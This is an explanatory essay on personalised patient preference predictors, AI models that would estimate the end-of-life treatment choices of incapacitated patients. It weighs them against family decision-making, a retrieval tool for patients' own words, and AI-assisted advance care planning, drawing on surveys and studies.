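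S can no longer think about death, so the loss would fall on her family and on healthy people who expected to leave the question to a machine later. But the loss might not occur at all, because if a P4 interviewed people about dying, many of them would probably think harder about it than they ever had.

### Understanding the patient's reasons

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that a P4 would fail to respect patients fully even if developers solved all its technical problems. A prediction can be right by chance, so they think respect must also depend on how someone reaches the decision and on who makes it. They set two conditions, and a language model meets neither. The decision-maker must understand and apply the patient's own reasoning, which requires a rich relationship with the patient. The decision-maker must also be an autonomous agent, with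 consciousness and free will, who can recognise the patient as another.

Earp and colleagues reject the first condition. In their 2026 reply they imagine a grandfather who wants a particular decision about treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of recovering his full mental abilities. His family may not know why he wants this, but knowing what he wants helps them. Their 2024 paper describes a surrogate who doesn't know a patient's reasons but correctly reports what the patient recently told her. Hardly anyone would say she had failed to respect the patient.

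These examples are convincing but limited, because in the second the patient has already stated a preference, and a predictor is for cases in which nobody has heard one. The patient's reasons matter more in those cases. An insurer's offer to pay might change the grandfather's mind if he wanted to avoid treatment because of the cost to his family, but not if he dreaded being helpless. Gligorov and Randall, two other critics, argue that predicting well requires a model of someone's beliefs, desires and fears and of how these fit together. This is a reason to expect mistakes from a system without such a model, and researchers can test whether it makes them. Starke and Jox make the stronger claim that even a system that made no mistakes would not fully respect the patient.

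Bishop argues that a static record cannot account for experiences that transform people, such as a spiritual insight or the love of their family. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on fixed memories of past conversations. They are partly right, but a wife who visited her husband every day of his illness may have seen a change that he never wrote down.

Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could help people understand the patient's reasons. Its explanation might include, for instance, a 1990 email in which John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as Jack's father was after a stroke. The family could then judge how much this mattered. A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its prediction, but the email, if it exists, is still evidence of John's wishes. In this case, the P4 is useful mainly because it searched John's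 correspondence.

The second condition does not seem to apply if a person makes the decision and the P4 only advises. Starke and Jox doubt that this arrangement would last. They argue that once a predictor had proved more accurate than surrogates, surrogates would no longer feel able to disagree with it, and hospitals might not allow them to. They also worry that relatives would be glad to escape the responsibility, which a machine cannot bear. Nobody can check afterwards whether an end-of-life decision was right, so somebody has to live with having made it.

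Many surrogates would also fail the first condition. S's husband might meet it, but a cousin who met her twice or a court-appointed guardian would not. All three meet the second condition just by being people. Anyone who relies on the second condition has to explain why a guardian who knows nothing about S would respect her autonomy in a way that a well-founded prediction could not.

Starke and Jox called for research to test whether preference prediction works, and both later worked on the machine-learning model that a Swiss team tested in 2025.

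### Whether people's words show what they are really like

Some critics doubt that a P4 would reflect the patient's real self. Rahimzadeh, and separately Ballantyne and Style, point out that people use social media to present a selected version of their lives. Gligorov and Randall add that fear of disapproval influences what people say in public. If S posted mostly about running and travel, a model might treat an active life as the only thing that mattered to her and predict that she would refuse to live without one. Her family would then be acting on a prediction based partly on an image she had created.

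In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 need not use social media, but they partly defend using it. Some people, especially those who find it hard to open up face to face, express themselves more honestly online. In one study, people who felt more able to show their "true self" online posted more often on Facebook and revealed more about their feelings. Earp and colleagues suggest that such patterns might help identify users whose posts are more authentic.

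This is a weak way to assess a particular patient. The study relied on people's own ratings of how well they expressed themselves, and even an honest user may never have posted honestly about dying. Trusting S's posts because people who post as often as she did tend to be sincere would also mean relying on a group statistic, which personal data were meant to avoid.

Their better reply is that people also present themselves selectively in advance care planning. A man filling in a directive with his daughter beside him may emphasise religion and family, and say nothing about how much he values his freedom. What relatives remember also depends on how the person presented herself to them. S's husband and her parents each know how she talked to them, which might be one reason they disagree. A P4 with access to her messages to her husband, parents and friends could at least show that she said different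 things to different people, though it could not establish which version was the real S, and perhaps no single one was.

How people choose to present themselves can also reveal their values. Suppose S had often written that she admired her grandfather for refusing a last operation, but would have accepted any treatment once she was frightened enough. Her posts might be a good guide to what she thought she ought to choose, even though they would predict her actual choice poorly.

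### The actual choice or the patient's values

The philosopher Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict the choice the patient would make with capacity or the choice that best fits the patient's values and fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues choose the second, so they would give intravenous drugs to the patient who would have refused them out of fear of needles.

In this case they are probably right. If the patient is unconscious, he will not see or feel the needle, and respecting his refusal could let him die of an infection because of a fear he can no longer experience. He might well have wanted others to ignore it. Authenticity, the broader idea of autonomy, supports the same answer because he does not endorse the fear. So does John's principle, if the patient would not have regarded the fear as a good reason for refusing.

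But the answer departs from substituted judgment in its literal sense, since it is not what the patient would have chosen. If the man had been competent and had refused the drip out of fear, his doctors would generally have had to accept his refusal. If autonomy consists in deciding for oneself, as Annoni argues, accepting even a fearful refusal would have respected his autonomy. It is hard to see how overriding the same refusal after he loses consciousness could also respect it.

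Other cases are less clear than the fear of needles. Suppose S had said that she would hate to depend on other people for everything. Her husband might see this as one of her deepest values, and her parents might see it as a fear that she would have overcome, as many disabled people do. A developer or doctor who had to classify the remark could easily follow their own view of what is reasonable. The prediction would then be closer to a judgment about her best interests than to a substituted judgment.

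One way to limit this is to disregard only what patients have disowned. A man who has said that his fear of needles is ridiculous and that he wishes he could get over it has given others permission to discount it. S said nothing like this about dependence. A P4 would need such a statement in its data, because a medical record of several refused injections looks the same whether the patient refused out of fear or conviction.

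Earp and colleagues say that in most cases the two aims lead to the same treatment. If so, it might be better for a P4 to predict the patient's actual choice, which researchers can check with competent people, and for the family to correct the prediction when they know about something like the needles.

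## The case for leaving the decision to the family

S might have wanted her husband to decide for her even if he misjudged what she would have chosen. People who would leave treatment decisions to the family think that who decides can matter as much as whether the decision matches the patient's preference. When Shalowitz and colleagues proposed their treatment indicator, which they had found to be as accurate as surrogates, they asked whether it is more important which decisions get made or who makes them. They also asked how much deciding helps relatives come to terms with a tragedy and how much it burdens them.

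### Kim's argument

Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, argues that Rid and Wendler put too much weight on accuracy. He points out that when researchers ask people again later about their preferences for future treatment, only roughly 60 to 80 per cent give the same answer. Researchers can test a predictor only against such answers, so Kim thinks they could never show that its accuracy exceeds this range. Surrogates, who are accurate 68 per cent of the time on average, are already within it.

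The limit is real, but it may be higher than Kim suggests. Suppose 70 per cent of people repeat their answer to a question. This could happen if everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 18 per cent of the time, since two answers from the same person would then match about 70 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70). A predictor that knew everyone's settled view would correctly predict 82 per cent of answers.

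Suppose instead that 40 per cent of people always give the same answer and the other 60 per cent answer at random. Again 70 per cent will repeat their answer, but even a perfect predictor could guess only half of the random answers correctly, so it would be right 70 per cent of the time. Kim's limit is therefore exact if all the inconsistency comes from people with no settled view, and too low if some comes from people who have one. In this example, the best possible predictor would be between 2 and 14 percentage points more accurate than the average surrogate.

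In 2024 Earp and colleagues accepted that surrogates may already be as accurate as anyone can be, but said the only way to find out is to build a predictor and compare the two. The study by Houts and colleagues already provides some evidence against Kim. A simple model predicted older outpatients' answers better than their surrogates did, so those surrogates had not reached the limit of accuracy.

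Kim also argues that a sizable minority of people may have no preference to predict. A man who has never thought about tube feeding, for example, may have no view about it. A predictor would still produce a probability for him based on other people's answers, and some of those people answered only because the questionnaire required it. If he has no preference, his family cannot get it wrong, and it seems natural to let them decide. One reply is that he may have firm views about pain or dependence, and would work out an answer from those if he had to. That is probably true of many people, but some would be torn however long they thought about it.

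The part of Kim's argument that matters most for families would hold even if predictors were very accurate. He thinks many people, perhaps most, express their autonomy as much by entrusting decisions to their relatives as by trying to control them. Suppose a man appoints his daughter as his surrogate and tells her to do whatever she thinks best. If she later refuses a treatment he would have accepted, a study of surrogates' accuracy would count this as an error, but she has done what he asked. Appointing her was also an act of self-determination in Annoni's sense.

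This argument gives S's husband less support, because she never appointed him. His defenders could say that most married women would want their husband to decide, but that is only naked statistical evidence about what she would want.

It also matters why people trust their relatives to decide. A woman who names her sister because her sister knows her best has a reason to welcome anything that helps her sister predict better. If she names her sister because they are close, she may not want a stranger or program to replace her, even a more accurate one. Distrust of the healthcare system may be another reason. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, the wish to have loved ones decide is particularly strong in marginalised groups, especially African Americans, who more often suspect that healthcare systems limit the treatment they can receive. For them, a relative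 may be a safeguard against the hospital as well as a source of information.

### What people say they want

Researchers first asked patients about a population predictor in a survey published in 2016. They invited 1,955 patients of George Washington University Hospital in Washington, DC, and 1,169 took part. Participants imagined that a car accident had left them unable to decide, and that their doctors could look up which treatments people of the same gender and of similar age, education and cultural background would want. At first, 55 per cent thought this sounded like a good idea and 45 per cent a bad one. A later question asked how doctors should use the information in the participant's own case.

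| How doctors should use the prediction | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family, who then decide | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family believes the patient would want something else | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family disagrees | 7.1% |
| Not at all | 15.2% |

The first three rows add up to the 79 per cent support that advocates of a predictor often cite. About a sixth of the participants skipped the question, but the researchers calculated that roughly two-thirds would support a predictor even if four in five of those who skipped it were opposed. Before this question, the survey had told participants that the information might make the decision less stressful for their family and might increase their chances of getting the treatment they wanted. Frey, Herzog and Hertwig (2018), in *Deciding on behalf of others*, note that there was no evidence yet for the second claim,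 so the wording may have inflated support.

The survey supports giving families a prediction, but only 7 per cent of respondents would let it override the family. When asked what doctors should do if a predictor improved accuracy, 13 per cent chose the more accurate method even if it meant their family would not help decide. Most opponents who gave a reason said they were unique or their family already knew what they wanted. African-American participants were more likely than white participants to call the predictor a good idea, although the two groups did not differ about its use in their own case. Distrust of hospitals may therefore not extend to predictors, at least when the family keeps the final say.

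In 2012, Frey and colleagues surveyed a more representative group by telephone: 2,010 people in Germany and Switzerland. Half, chosen at random, imagined being a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease or in a coma who had left no clear instructions. The other half imagined being a close relative of such a patient. Both groups rated, from 1 to 10, six ways of making a life-or-death treatment decision for the patient.

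| Who or what decides | Median rating as the patient | Median rating as a relative |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate the patient has named | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| The family, by discussion and consensus | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| The family, by majority vote | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| A relative assigned by law | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| The choice most similar patients would make | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| A doctor | 2.4 | 2.8 |

This does not contradict the Washington survey, because the German and Swiss respondents were rating the majority's choice as a replacement for the family, which few people in Washington wanted either. The telephone survey included no questions about families using a prediction when they discuss the decision. Its results therefore show that people want their relatives to decide, but provide very little evidence about whether they would want their relatives to have a prediction to help them.

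### Whether families sacrifice accuracy

Patients would have to trade accuracy for a process they like if the most popular ways of deciding were also the least accurate. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, looked for such a conflict among 253 members of 64 Swiss families. One randomly chosen member of each family played the patient and said whether they would want treatment in 24 scenarios, such as antibiotics for pneumonia while in a persistent vegetative state. The other members predicted these answers, first separately and then together after a discussion.

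The surrogate the patient had chosen was right 68 per cent of the time, and the relative Swiss law would assign was right 70 per cent. Family discussion was right 71 per cent of the time and majority voting 72 per cent, while a family member picked at random would have been right 67 per cent of the time. None of these differences was statistically reliable. People can therefore use the procedure they prefer within the family without losing accuracy, and Frey and colleagues conclude that the law should give more weight to those preferences.

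Averaged across methods, families' predictions were right 85 per cent of the time in scenarios where most patients wanted treatment, but only 60 per cent of the time where patients were divided. In the divided scenarios, only discussion and voting did better than chance at distinguishing patients who wanted treatment from those who did not. Every method except voting was also biased towards predicting that the patient would want treatment. Voting avoided this partly because the researchers counted ties as refusals.

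But we cannot tell from these results whether families would lose accuracy by refusing to use a predictor, because nobody tested one on the same answers. For comparison, Frey and colleagues had only the accuracy of statistical rules in earlier studies, which used different scenarios. They suggest that knowing what most patients want could help a family's discussion, partly because it might reveal a bias towards treatment.

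S's family shows the limits of deciding together. Her husband and parents have already failed to reach a consensus, and in a vote her parents would outnumber her husband two to one. Voting improves accuracy only if the voters tend to make different mistakes. Her parents probably share many memories and hopes, so they may make the same mistakes.

### When patients and surrogates disagree about how to decide

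For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Clinicians at four hospitals in Atlanta, Philadelphia and Washington referred them to the researchers, so they may not be typical of surrogates. Of the 26, 21 said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate.

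Several saw it as a starting point for their own thinking. One thought it could teach surrogates that their job is to decide as the patient would, which many do not realise at first. A woman caring for her husband of more than 60 years was reassured that other people had contributed answers, because it meant she was "not alone in this mess". The abstract says the other five were opposed because they preferred to decide by the patient's best interests, but the results section also mentions a fear that algorithms discriminate and doubts about who could supply the information for a patient without close relatives.

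Supporters and opponents of predictors largely agreed (24 of 26) that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use one. They reasoned that surrogates are responsible for the decision and should therefore control how they make it. Some also feared that a hospital could otherwise use a predictor to deny patients expensive care.

Howard and colleagues believe this reveals a fundamental disagreement, because earlier research found that most patients would rather have their preferences predicted accurately than spare their family stress. A wife might refuse to look at a predictor that her husband wanted. Mainz's argument implies that a son might also insist on using one when his father hated the idea.

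This conflict does occur, but probably less often than the interviews suggest. Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, found that no single goal had priority for a clear majority of patients. Most participants in the Washington survey would either let their family decide after seeing the prediction or let the family object to it. In the German and Swiss survey, people gave similar ratings whether they imagined being the patient or a relative. The clearest difference was that they liked the option of a relative assigned by law less when they imagined being a relative.

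When a patient and a surrogate disagree, Kim's argument favours the patient. If relatives have authority because the patient entrusted it to them, the patient can also set conditions, such as consulting a predictor or ignoring it. Having to live with the decision is a good reason to let a surrogate decline the role, but a much weaker reason to let her accept it and then disregard the conditions. Howard and colleagues recommend that patients and surrogates discuss this in advance, and that patients who cannot reach an agreement consider naming someone else.

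Unlimited discretion would also carry the risk that families override preferences they know about. In a nationally representative American experiment, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) described hospitalised older adults to members of the public and varied at random whether the patient had dementia. Participants were more likely to ignore a patient's preferences about life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia. The patients were imaginary, and a daughter might be more faithful to her own mother's wishes. But if people sometimes override known preferences, predicting preferences more accurately will not always change what happens to the patient.

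### Pressure on relatives and doctors

Several critics of the P4 worry about how it would affect families making the decision. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues argue that families may find it hard to resist what seems to be a direct, numerical answer to a painful question. Others fear that relatives who disagree with the prediction would have to meet a higher burden of proof. If a program put the chance that S would refuse tube feeding at 80 per cent, her father might feel that he needed a letter or an email to dispute it, when all he had was his sense of how she usually dealt with hardship.

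In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say that doctors already expect families to give reasons when they disagree about treatment. They would offer families counselling about how the P4 works and let them decide whether to consider its output, with a presumption in favour of using it if the patient is known to have wanted it. This choice would protect a family whose members agree not to use the P4. In S's case, however, her husband could ask for a prediction that her parents did not want, and they would have to respond to it if it supported him.

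Earp and colleagues also see a possible benefit in making relatives explain why they disagree with the P4, though they admit that this could be stressful. The relatives might notice that money, their own preferences or their own emotional needs were influencing them. But the requirement could also be unfair, because a predictor that was right 75 per cent of the time would contradict roughly one in four relatives who had judged the patient correctly. These relatives might then have to defend their motives as well as their judgment.

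A prediction might help relatives who find it hard to take charge. Earp and colleagues give the example of an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and now has to decide for that parent. But someone used to deferring might simply defer to the P4, as Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear.

Critics disagree about whether doctors would gain or lose influence. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko think that relying on a P4 while excluding the people close to the patient could make doctors more paternalistic. Both would include friends and support workers in the conversation as well as family. Riddle expects doctors to lose influence. He argues that if a P4 is valuable because it does not panic or reason badly under stress, hospitals would have to keep doctors out of the decision to get the benefit, and patients would lose what doctors contribute. Earp and colleagues call this a false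 dichotomy, since a P4 that only advises doctors could keep enough of its advantages to be worthwhile. This seems right in principle, but nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

Mertes warns that patients who are still competent might speak less openly with their doctors if a P4 learned from recordings of their conversations. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody would record a conversation without explicit consent, and that developers could use other data instead. Consent only partly solves the problem, because a patient who agrees to be recorded may still be more guarded.

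According to Earp and colleagues, Benzinger and colleagues found German anaesthesiologists and internists generally hesitant about using AI to predict patients' preferences. The doctors worried that they could not see how the system reached its answer, that care would become less individual and that AI would miss ethically important details of the situation. They also thought AI might be more objective, reduce bias and save time. Earp and colleagues suggest that fears of dehumanised care may come from unfamiliarity with the technology. That may be part of the explanation, but these doctors regularly deal with families in such situations, so their concern about missing context should be tested.

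### Whether a prediction would ease relatives' distress

Wendler and Rid's review describes the strain on surrogates, which can be severe. Howard and colleagues cite a study of intensive care in which a third of relatives had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 per cent of those who made end-of-life decisions.

No published study appears to have measured whether giving relatives a prediction reduces this distress or adds to it. The patients in Washington and the surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed could only imagine a predictor. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to test the effect on surrogates' stress.

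Other attempts to help relatives show why a test is necessary. In one trial, palliative care teams met with the families of chronically critically ill patients to give them information and emotional support. The meetings did not reduce anxiety or depression, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Another programme combined emotional support with frequent communication in intensive care. It improved relatives' ratings of the communication but did not reduce their emotional burden.

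Predictors may also affect confident and uncertain relatives differently. Five of the 26 surrogates in the interviews saw no need for a predictor because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted. Howard and colleagues note that such confidence is associated with less distress, even though confident relatives are often wrong. A predictor could help these patients most when it contradicts their relatives, but that is also when it would be most likely to upset the relatives. A trial would therefore need to report results for the two groups separately, because an average could hide harm to one group if the other felt relief.

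## The case for finding or recording the patient's own words

If S's family can read her message to a friend about wanting to live, it is not obvious why they need a model to turn it into a prediction. Beatrice Marchegiani bases a general argument against the P4 on this point in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026). She would use AI to find what patients have said and leave the interpretation to their families and doctors. Other critics would rather help people record their wishes while they still can.

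### Marchegiani's dilemma

In Marchegiani's account, a P4 has two aims. Its prediction should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should rest on evidence of the patient's own values rather than on statistics about other people. She argues that it cannot usefully achieve both:

1. The patient's digital records either contain evidence that bears directly on the decision or they do not.
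2. If they do, the P4 can only reproduce what that evidence already shows, and people would learn more by reading it themselves.
3. If they do not, the P4 has to rely on patterns it has learned from other people, as a population predictor does.
4. A P4 is therefore either unnecessary or unhelpful.

In the second case the P4 may also mislead the patient's family, who would probably assume that a model trained on her messages was reporting her views. They would have no reliable way to check, because fine-tuning spreads the messages across the model's parameters.

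### Three versions of Alice

Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. She might survive on life support but would be completely paralysed for the rest of her life. She has no advance directive.

In the first version of the case, Alice had discussed a news story about the right to die with one of her closest friends about a month before the crash. She wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 trained on her messages predicts that she would refuse life support. Marchegiani accepts that this is accurate, but from the prediction alone the family would not learn that the remark was recent, or that it came from a long and thoughtful conversation with someone Alice trusted.

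People can dread a condition and still prefer it to death. Reading the message would also show them that Alice did not say whether she would rather die than live with the condition she dreaded.

In the second version, Alice never wrote about medical treatment, dying, religion or anything related. The P4 still predicts that she would want life support, and its prediction seems as authoritative as before. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to report its confidence, and one that did so reliably would be much less misleading here, though its prediction would still not be based on any evidence of Alice's own views.

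Marchegiani considers the third version, in which the evidence conflicts, the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this to her family and on social media. More recently she told a close friend that she doubted her faith and was rethinking the question, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. If her records contain 200 statements of the old view and five of the new doubts, a fine-tuned model will probably repeat the old view. Earp and colleagues suggest training for longer on more important sources, but that would not help if both views appear in private conversations from the same period.

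This is a weakness of fine-tuning on unsorted text. Developers could reduce it by keeping the date and recipient of each message in the training text, or by putting the messages into a prompt instead. A prompted model might detect that Alice was franker with her friend than with her family. It could also give this difference too much weight, since people can doubt a belief without giving it up.

### How the retriever would work

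Marchegiani's alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, which would search a patient's records and show the relevant passages word for word, each with its date, context and a link to the original. She outlines one way to build it, using a technique called vector search:

1. Software divides the patient's emails, messages and other records into short passages, keeping the date and source of each.
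2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A clinician enters a question, such as whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage. A language model turns it into two opposing statements, one accepting treatment and one refusing it.
4. The embedding model converts both statements into vectors, and the software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to each.
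5. A language model presents these passages as evidence for and against treatment.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the statement refusing treatment has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a message about a grandmother on a ventilator has (0.6, 0.8), and a message about dinner has (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have a length of 1, so we can find the similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the ventilator message and 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for the dinner message. The search would find the ventilator message even if it did not contain the words "brain damage".

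In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, the evidence against treatment includes a 2021 email in which she told her sister that life hooked up to machines is not living. The evidence for treatment includes a message she sent her partner during an illness scare, saying she did not want to leave her children alone. Marchegiani admits that mixed evidence like this may leave a family undecided, but thinks it is better than a single answer that hides the conflict.

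She also argues that the retriever would respect autonomy at least as well as a P4, even if Annoni is right that autonomy requires an act of self-determination. The records will occasionally contain such an act. For example, a patient might have decided, after a long exchange of texts with a friend, that she wanted to be an organ donor.

However, most messages are not decisions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports that the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, warned that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish. The retriever would often find something like Nancy Cruzan's remark to her housemate, which Missouri's highest court considered unreliable. A dated copy would establish what the patient said, but not whether she meant anyone to act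 on it.

### Selecting and labelling the evidence

The retriever also interprets the passages it finds. The sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and an email in which she tells new colleagues that her faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for it. But registering as a donor concerns what happens after death, and religious people disagree about life support. Both labels depend on generalisations about other people, which is what Marchegiani criticises in the P4. Unlike with the P4, though, Alice's family could see the passages and ignore the labels.

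Vector search may also match a passage to the wrong option. "I want to be kept alive" and "I do not want to be kept alive" share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding model may give them similar vectors. The search could then be good at finding passages about life support but poor at sorting them by the option the patient favoured. A language model could sort them instead, but it might misread a joke.

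The number of passages on each side matters too. If the retriever showed the five closest on each side, the family in the third version of the case would see five statements of Alice's old view and five of her doubts, but not that the first five were drawn from 200. Her doubts might not show in a P4's output, but this display would make her seem evenly divided.

It would also reveal those doubts to the relatives she had hidden them from. Marchegiani acknowledges that quoting messages exposes more than a prediction does, and that a search might disclose a patient's sexual orientation or extramarital affairs. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. That person could leave out an irrelevant affair, but leaving out Alice's doubts to protect her privacy would remove the most important evidence in the file.

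### Combining weak clues

Weak evidence can still be useful, but the dilemma assumes that relevant evidence is either present or absent. Suppose that before reading a patient's messages we think she is equally likely to accept or refuse a treatment. We then find ten remarks, on subjects such as risk, independence and hospitals, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. One remark alone raises the probability of refusal only from 50 to 57 per cent. If the ten are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.3 to the power of 10, or about 13.8, which raises the probability to 93 per cent.

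A retriever might miss most of these remarks, because none is very close in meaning to a statement about life support. A family that saw all ten might dismiss them one by one. A good predictor could combine them, which would make it useful in cases between the two sides of Marchegiani's dilemma. But the calculation exaggerates the benefit if the remarks are not independent. Ten complaints written during the same bad week in hospital might be little more evidence than one, and nobody has shown that a language model can judge well how independent such remarks are.

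Marchegiani accepts that only testing can show how accurate a P4 is without direct evidence. She says researchers should compare it with both the retriever and surrogates, and that it would probably need a significant advantage to justify its lack of transparency. She reports no test of the retriever either. A useful experiment would give some surrogates the retrieved passages and others a P4's prediction, and compare how well each group predicted the choices of patients who could still answer.

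The nearest available evidence concerns medical notes. In *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract patients' priorities and other details from 100 notes of goals-of-care conversations. The average cosine similarity between its answers and nurses' was 0.77 for patients' priorities and 0.61 for the name of the person who should decide. These scores measure similarity of meaning, not the percentage of correct answers. A doctor who rated 20 of the notes without knowing who had annotated them gave the model an average of 3 out of 5 and the nurses 4.

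That is a mediocre result on a fairly easy task, since doctors had written every note specifically to record such a conversation. A patient's private messages would be much harder to search. The model was not among the most capable available in 2026, so a newer one might do better. Ekbote and colleagues propose linking each extracted detail to the note it came from, so doctors could check it.

### Predictions with sources

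Much of Marchegiani's case is against fine-tuning rather than prediction. A prompted model could read the retrieved passages, make a prediction and cite the messages that support it, which the family could then check. This approach would keep the retriever's main advantage while also weighing many clues together.

Marchegiani objects that prompting would not scale, because years of someone's digital records would probably exceed a model's input limit. This is now doubtful for many patients. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept a million tokens, or very roughly 700,000 words of English, and other leading models have since reached similar limits. A patient's 500,000 words of emails would fit. Two decades of emails, messages and documents might not, and a model can miss a passage in a very long input. But the limit matters little if a search first selects a few hundred passages, as the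 retriever would anyway.

### Asking people to write it down

Marchegiani regards advance directives as the gold standard and would use her retriever only when a patient has none. Mertes (2024), in *The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, questions the need for a P4. She compares advance directives to a "simple hammer" that would have done the job more efficiently, and argues that making a P4 accurate could take more effort than helping people write directives. According to Marchegiani, Battisti similarly argues that AI should help patients create directives instead of predicting the preferences of those who can no longer decide.

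Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, give two reasons for preferring a directive to even a very accurate prediction. First, a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed, while a prediction is an inference. Second, a directive is itself a decision. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Similarly, a will gives a house to the chosen heir as well as showing whom the owner wanted to inherit it.

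The argument about effort is weaker against a P4 built from existing emails, because the patient doesn't have to do anything. Sharadin mentions very strong incentives as a possible way to get more people to complete directives. They would probably work, but someone who signed a form for a reward might not think hard about what it said.

### The record of advance care planning

Earp and colleagues reply that health services have promoted directives for decades with limited success, and that planning often fails to improve care even when people do it. They rely on *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), in which the palliative care doctors Morrison, Meier and Arnold wrote that conversations held well before a decision had not improved later care as hoped. The doctors cite a 2018 review of 80 systematic reviews, covering about 1,600 original articles. It found no evidence that planning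 influenced medical decisions at the end of life, made care more likely to match patients' goals, or improved how patients and families rated the care.

Morrison argues that advance care planning achieves its aims only if eight steps all succeed, according to *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning*. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, all eight would succeed only 43 per cent of the time. Perfecting one step would raise this to just 48 per cent.

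Other studies are more favourable. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* cites a review of 113 mostly American studies in which planning tended to reduce life-prolonging treatment and hospital stays and increase palliative care. It also cites an analysis of 22,661 responses from bereaved people in England that linked planning to fewer hospital admissions near the end of life. Less treatment is an improvement only for patients who wanted less. The main problem with these associations, even in large samples, is that people who dislike hospitals may be more likely to make a plan.

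*Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care* reports that results varied with patients' priorities and that most American hospitals give life-prolonging care unless a document directs otherwise. A directive would therefore probably make more difference to someone who wants to refuse treatment than to someone who wants everything possible.

The disappointing evidence on advance directives does not clearly favour prediction. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) could help where a directive was missing or did not cover the situation. But a prediction would have to pass through many of the same steps as a directive before it changed anyone's care. Doctors who ignore a patient's written instructions, or are too busy to discuss them, may well do the same with a prediction.

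Diane Meier, a doctor, would focus on asking seriously ill patients to choose a surrogate, according to I.M. Matters' *Rethinking advance care planning* (2022). This is simpler than anticipating every treatment, and it gives patients control over who decides. It may not lead to better predictions of what patients would want, because the 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin.

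### Drafts that the patient corrects

Prediction can also support planning. Ballantyne and Style, two critics of the P4, suggested that it could draft a directive for people to approve or edit while they are still competent. Diaz Milian (2025) and Bhattacharyya propose a similar "P4-Assisted Living Will" in response to Annoni's objection. The patient's approval would turn the prediction into a decision, and reviewing the draft would let the patient correct mistakes that nobody could detect after the patient had lost capacity.

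A draft might encourage people who would never start with a blank form to record their wishes. A woman who reads a prediction that she would refuse a ventilator might realise that she would accept one for a week but not for a year. But she might also agree to a plausible draft without reading it closely, and doctors would then treat the model's guess as her considered instruction. Asking her the most important questions before showing her the predictions would help prevent this. Comparing her answers with the draft would also test the model's accuracy.

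Funer and Hempeler describe a related tool that tells users what proportion of people like them would want resuscitation at a given chance of survival. Users can see that the information comes from other people, but they may still be inclined to follow the majority.

### AI assistants for planning

AI can also support planning without predicting anything. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *PreCare*, began by observing planning consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. A social worker there recalled someone who said nothing during a consultation and then chose to receive every treatment. The relatives were shocked and kept asking questions afterwards. The person turned out to want to die with dignity, and had to sign a new document. A signed form can evidently be a poor record of what someone wants, though a person who changes their mind when relatives question them may be giving in to them.

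PreCare is a website with three assistants based on language models. The first interviews users about their values and asks follow-up questions. The second answers medical questions from a database that doctors have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each option, including side effects, costs and the demands on carers. Twelve participants compared the site with a version without the assistants. They explored their values more fully, learned more and felt more confident in their decisions when they had the assistants, and 11 of them preferred that version.

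These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people and do not show whether anyone later received the care they wanted, the outcome that matters to Morrison and colleagues. People also may not benefit from greater confidence if an assistant has misinformed them. Funer and Hempeler warn that such systems may invent medical information, oversimplify difficult choices or steer users towards particular answers.

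Other tools address other obstacles. Biller-Andorno and colleagues developed the Advance Care Compass, which simulates future states of health to help people work out their goals. *A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Chinese health workers can use to practise advance care planning conversations. Reminders in electronic records can prompt doctors to start these conversations, and shared registries can make a directive easier to find.

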